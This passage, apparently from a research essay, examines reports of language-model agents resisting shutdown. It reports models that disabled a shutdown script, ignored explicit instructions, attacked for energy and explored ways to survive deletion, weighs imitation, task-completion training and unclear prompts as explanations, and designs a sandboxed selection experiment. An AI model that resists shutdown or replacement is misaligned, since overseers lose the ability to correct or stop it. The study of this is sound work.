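The models in these tests are now more than a year old, so their rates of resistance may not hold for current ones. The second Emergence World put newer models under a similar threat by falsely telling agents that human lawmakers were preparing to close their world. Barkley reports that agents who believed humans might end the experiment explored ways to survive deletion. But each agent had an overall goal for its life in the town, which it couldn't pursue if the town closed. If that goal resembled the one in the first study, the agents' instructions included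 staying alive.

### Four explanations for the same behavior

An agent that kills for energy or disables a shutdown script may value its own survival, but there are at least three other explanations.

An agent that acts to survive may be imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami favor this explanation. It fits the finding that GPT-4o attacked less often when a single sentence presented the situation as a game, since people write about games differently from how they write about starvation. Imitation can still be dangerous, because an agent playing a part can disable a real shutdown script.

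Training may have taught the models to finish tasks, since companies reward them for solving problems. A model that learned to get around obstacles might treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. This could explain why some models disabled Palisade's shutdown script, since they had to stay on to finish the task, and why others walked into poison to reach treasure, since finishing that task seemed to require risking death.

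The model's instructions may have been unclear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results support this explanation for the models they tested, but unclear instructions do not easily explain the runs in which models tested by Palisade ignored an explicit instruction.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could let a model finish all its problems before it is told about the shutdown, and give it instructions that clearly permit the shutdown. If the model still resisted, neither an unfinished task nor a misunderstanding would explain it. Researchers could then rewrite the scene as a game, a dull maintenance notice and a science-fiction story. If the model's behavior changed with the genre, that would suggest imitation.

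A model that valued its survival for its own sake should resist shutdown in every version of the experiment, as long as it thought it could succeed. It should also refuse to make way for a replacement that would do its work better. Even then, researchers would have to find out whether it was protecting one running process or its weights.

### Agents that pass on their traits

Some researchers have let language-model agents pass descriptions or strategies to their successors.

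In a 2024 study, Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita gave each agent a short written description of its personality, which served as its gene. They used a language model to turn each description into a strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Agents with higher average scores had more descendants. To create mutations, they had a language model slightly rewrite a parent's description to make it more cooperative or more selfish. Cooperation evolved, but selfish personalities repeatedly spread through the population and cooperative ones then returned.

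This study had variation, inheritance and differences in success, so it was a real case of selection among traits that language models act out. But the traits varied mainly between cooperation and selfishness, and agents reproduced according to their scores in a game the researchers had chosen. Nothing in the game let an agent protect itself from deletion, so a wish to survive couldn't have helped it.

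In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied a looser kind of inheritance, in which new agents read the survivors' strategies before forming their own. The agents played a game in which one could give up resources and the other received twice as much. The richer half survived each generation. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and ended up much better off than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o.

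Here the strategies were more like advice than genes, because each new agent could change what it read. Each run used a single model, so the differences between Claude and the other models came from comparing separate runs, not from selection between Claude and GPT-4o agents.

| Study | Did values vary at the start? | Did copies inherit them? | Did success decide how many copies an agent left? |
|---|---|---|---|
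| Masumori and Ikegami | No, agents in a run had the same model and instructions | There were no differences in values to inherit | Yes, in the experiments with reproduction |
| Akkil and colleagues | Roles and personalities did, and models did in the mixed world | No, there were no copies | No, agents differed only in how long they lasted |
| Emergence World 2 | Roles and personalities did | No reported copies | No reported copies |
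| Palisade | No, each run tested one model | No | No |
| Suzuki and Arita | Yes, from cooperative to selfish | Yes, with small changes | Yes, through scores in a game |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies did | Partly, as newcomers could adapt what they read | Yes, the richer half stayed on |

None of these six studies both began with random values and selected for survival. Kanagawa and Doya's work on evolving reward functions came closer, but their agents weren't language models and had no reward for staying alive.

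### How to run the missing experiment

A direct test of the thought experiment would need agents that differ in what they want, can spend resources on it, and pass it on. It could work like this:

1. *Assign the values.* Write a list of 40 final values, such as wanting tidy accounts, proved theorems or many blue tiles. Include one for the agent's own continued running and one for having many copies. Give each value to ten agents, so that there are 400 in all. The list has to be fixed in advance.
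2. *Check that the values work.* Before the competition, offer each agent small choices between its assigned value and something else. Drop any value that doesn't reliably affect what agents choose.
3. *Build the world.* Let agents earn credits by doing simple jobs. They can spend them on running time, backups, copies or whatever they value. Each period, a simulated disk failure hits 5% of agents at random and ends those without a backup.
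4. *Keep the instructions neutral.* State that a process stops when its balance reaches zero. Don't tell agents to survive, and avoid words like "die", "kill" and "descendant".
5. *Let agents do their own copying.* An agent that buys a copy passes on its value exactly 99% of the time. Otherwise the copy gets a new value drawn from the original list. If all 400 places are full, the price of running time rises for everyone until some agents can't pay.
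6. *Run it for 100 periods*, recording every agent's value, spending, copies and end.

The experiment should simulate the copies on a sealed computer with no internet access. A new copy can be a database entry that the same model acts out, so the experiment wouldn't need any program that could really spread.

Two comparisons would show whether selection was responsible for the results. In the first, the software would keep the number of agents ended and the number copied in each period the same but choose the agents by lottery, so that only luck could change the mix of values. In the second, every copy would get a random value instead of its parent's, so values could become more common only by helping agents to last.

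The experiment would also need many runs, because with 40 values, some would probably do well by luck in any single run. A value held by ten of 400 agents starts with a share of 2.5%. If about a tenth of the agents are replaced in each period, luck alone would typically move the share of a neutral value, one that doesn't affect growth, by about three percentage points over 100 periods. But if agents that valued survival multiplied 2% faster per period, the share of that value would rise to about 16% on average. Over 20 runs, the average share of a neutral value should stay within a point or two of 2.5%, so an effect of that size would be easy to detect.

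If each agent made ten decisions per period, one run would require about 400,000 model calls, fewer than half the 850,000 that *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports for the second Emergence World. Twenty runs of the experiment and 20 of each comparison would require about 24 million calls, so a small, cheap model would be the practical choice. The researchers should still repeat some runs with a more capable model, because capable agents may protect themselves equally well whatever their values.

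After the competition, the researchers would offer each surviving agent a replacement that served its assigned value better, on condition that the agent shut down permanently. An agent that wanted tidy accounts should accept if it believed the offer, and one that wanted to keep running should refuse. The researchers could repeat the offer when the agent had a hundred copies and when it was the only copy left, to find out what it counted as itself.

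Writing an agent's values in its prompt has a serious weakness, because the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. An agent told to care only about blue tiles might still act like a person given that instruction, and protect itself because people do. The researchers could measure this by including agents with no assigned value. They could also train a small set of extra weights for each value, so that a copy inherited changes to the model as well as a sentence in its prompt.

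If agents that valued survival spread among weak models but not among strong ones, the result would support the argument that a direct wish to exist helps mainly agents that can't work out why survival serves their other goals. If they spread among strong models too, pursuing other goals must hurt capable agents' chances of spreading more than patience and foresight can help them. If the copy-valuers won, as they do in the four-type example, the survivors might quite readily sacrifice any one of the group.
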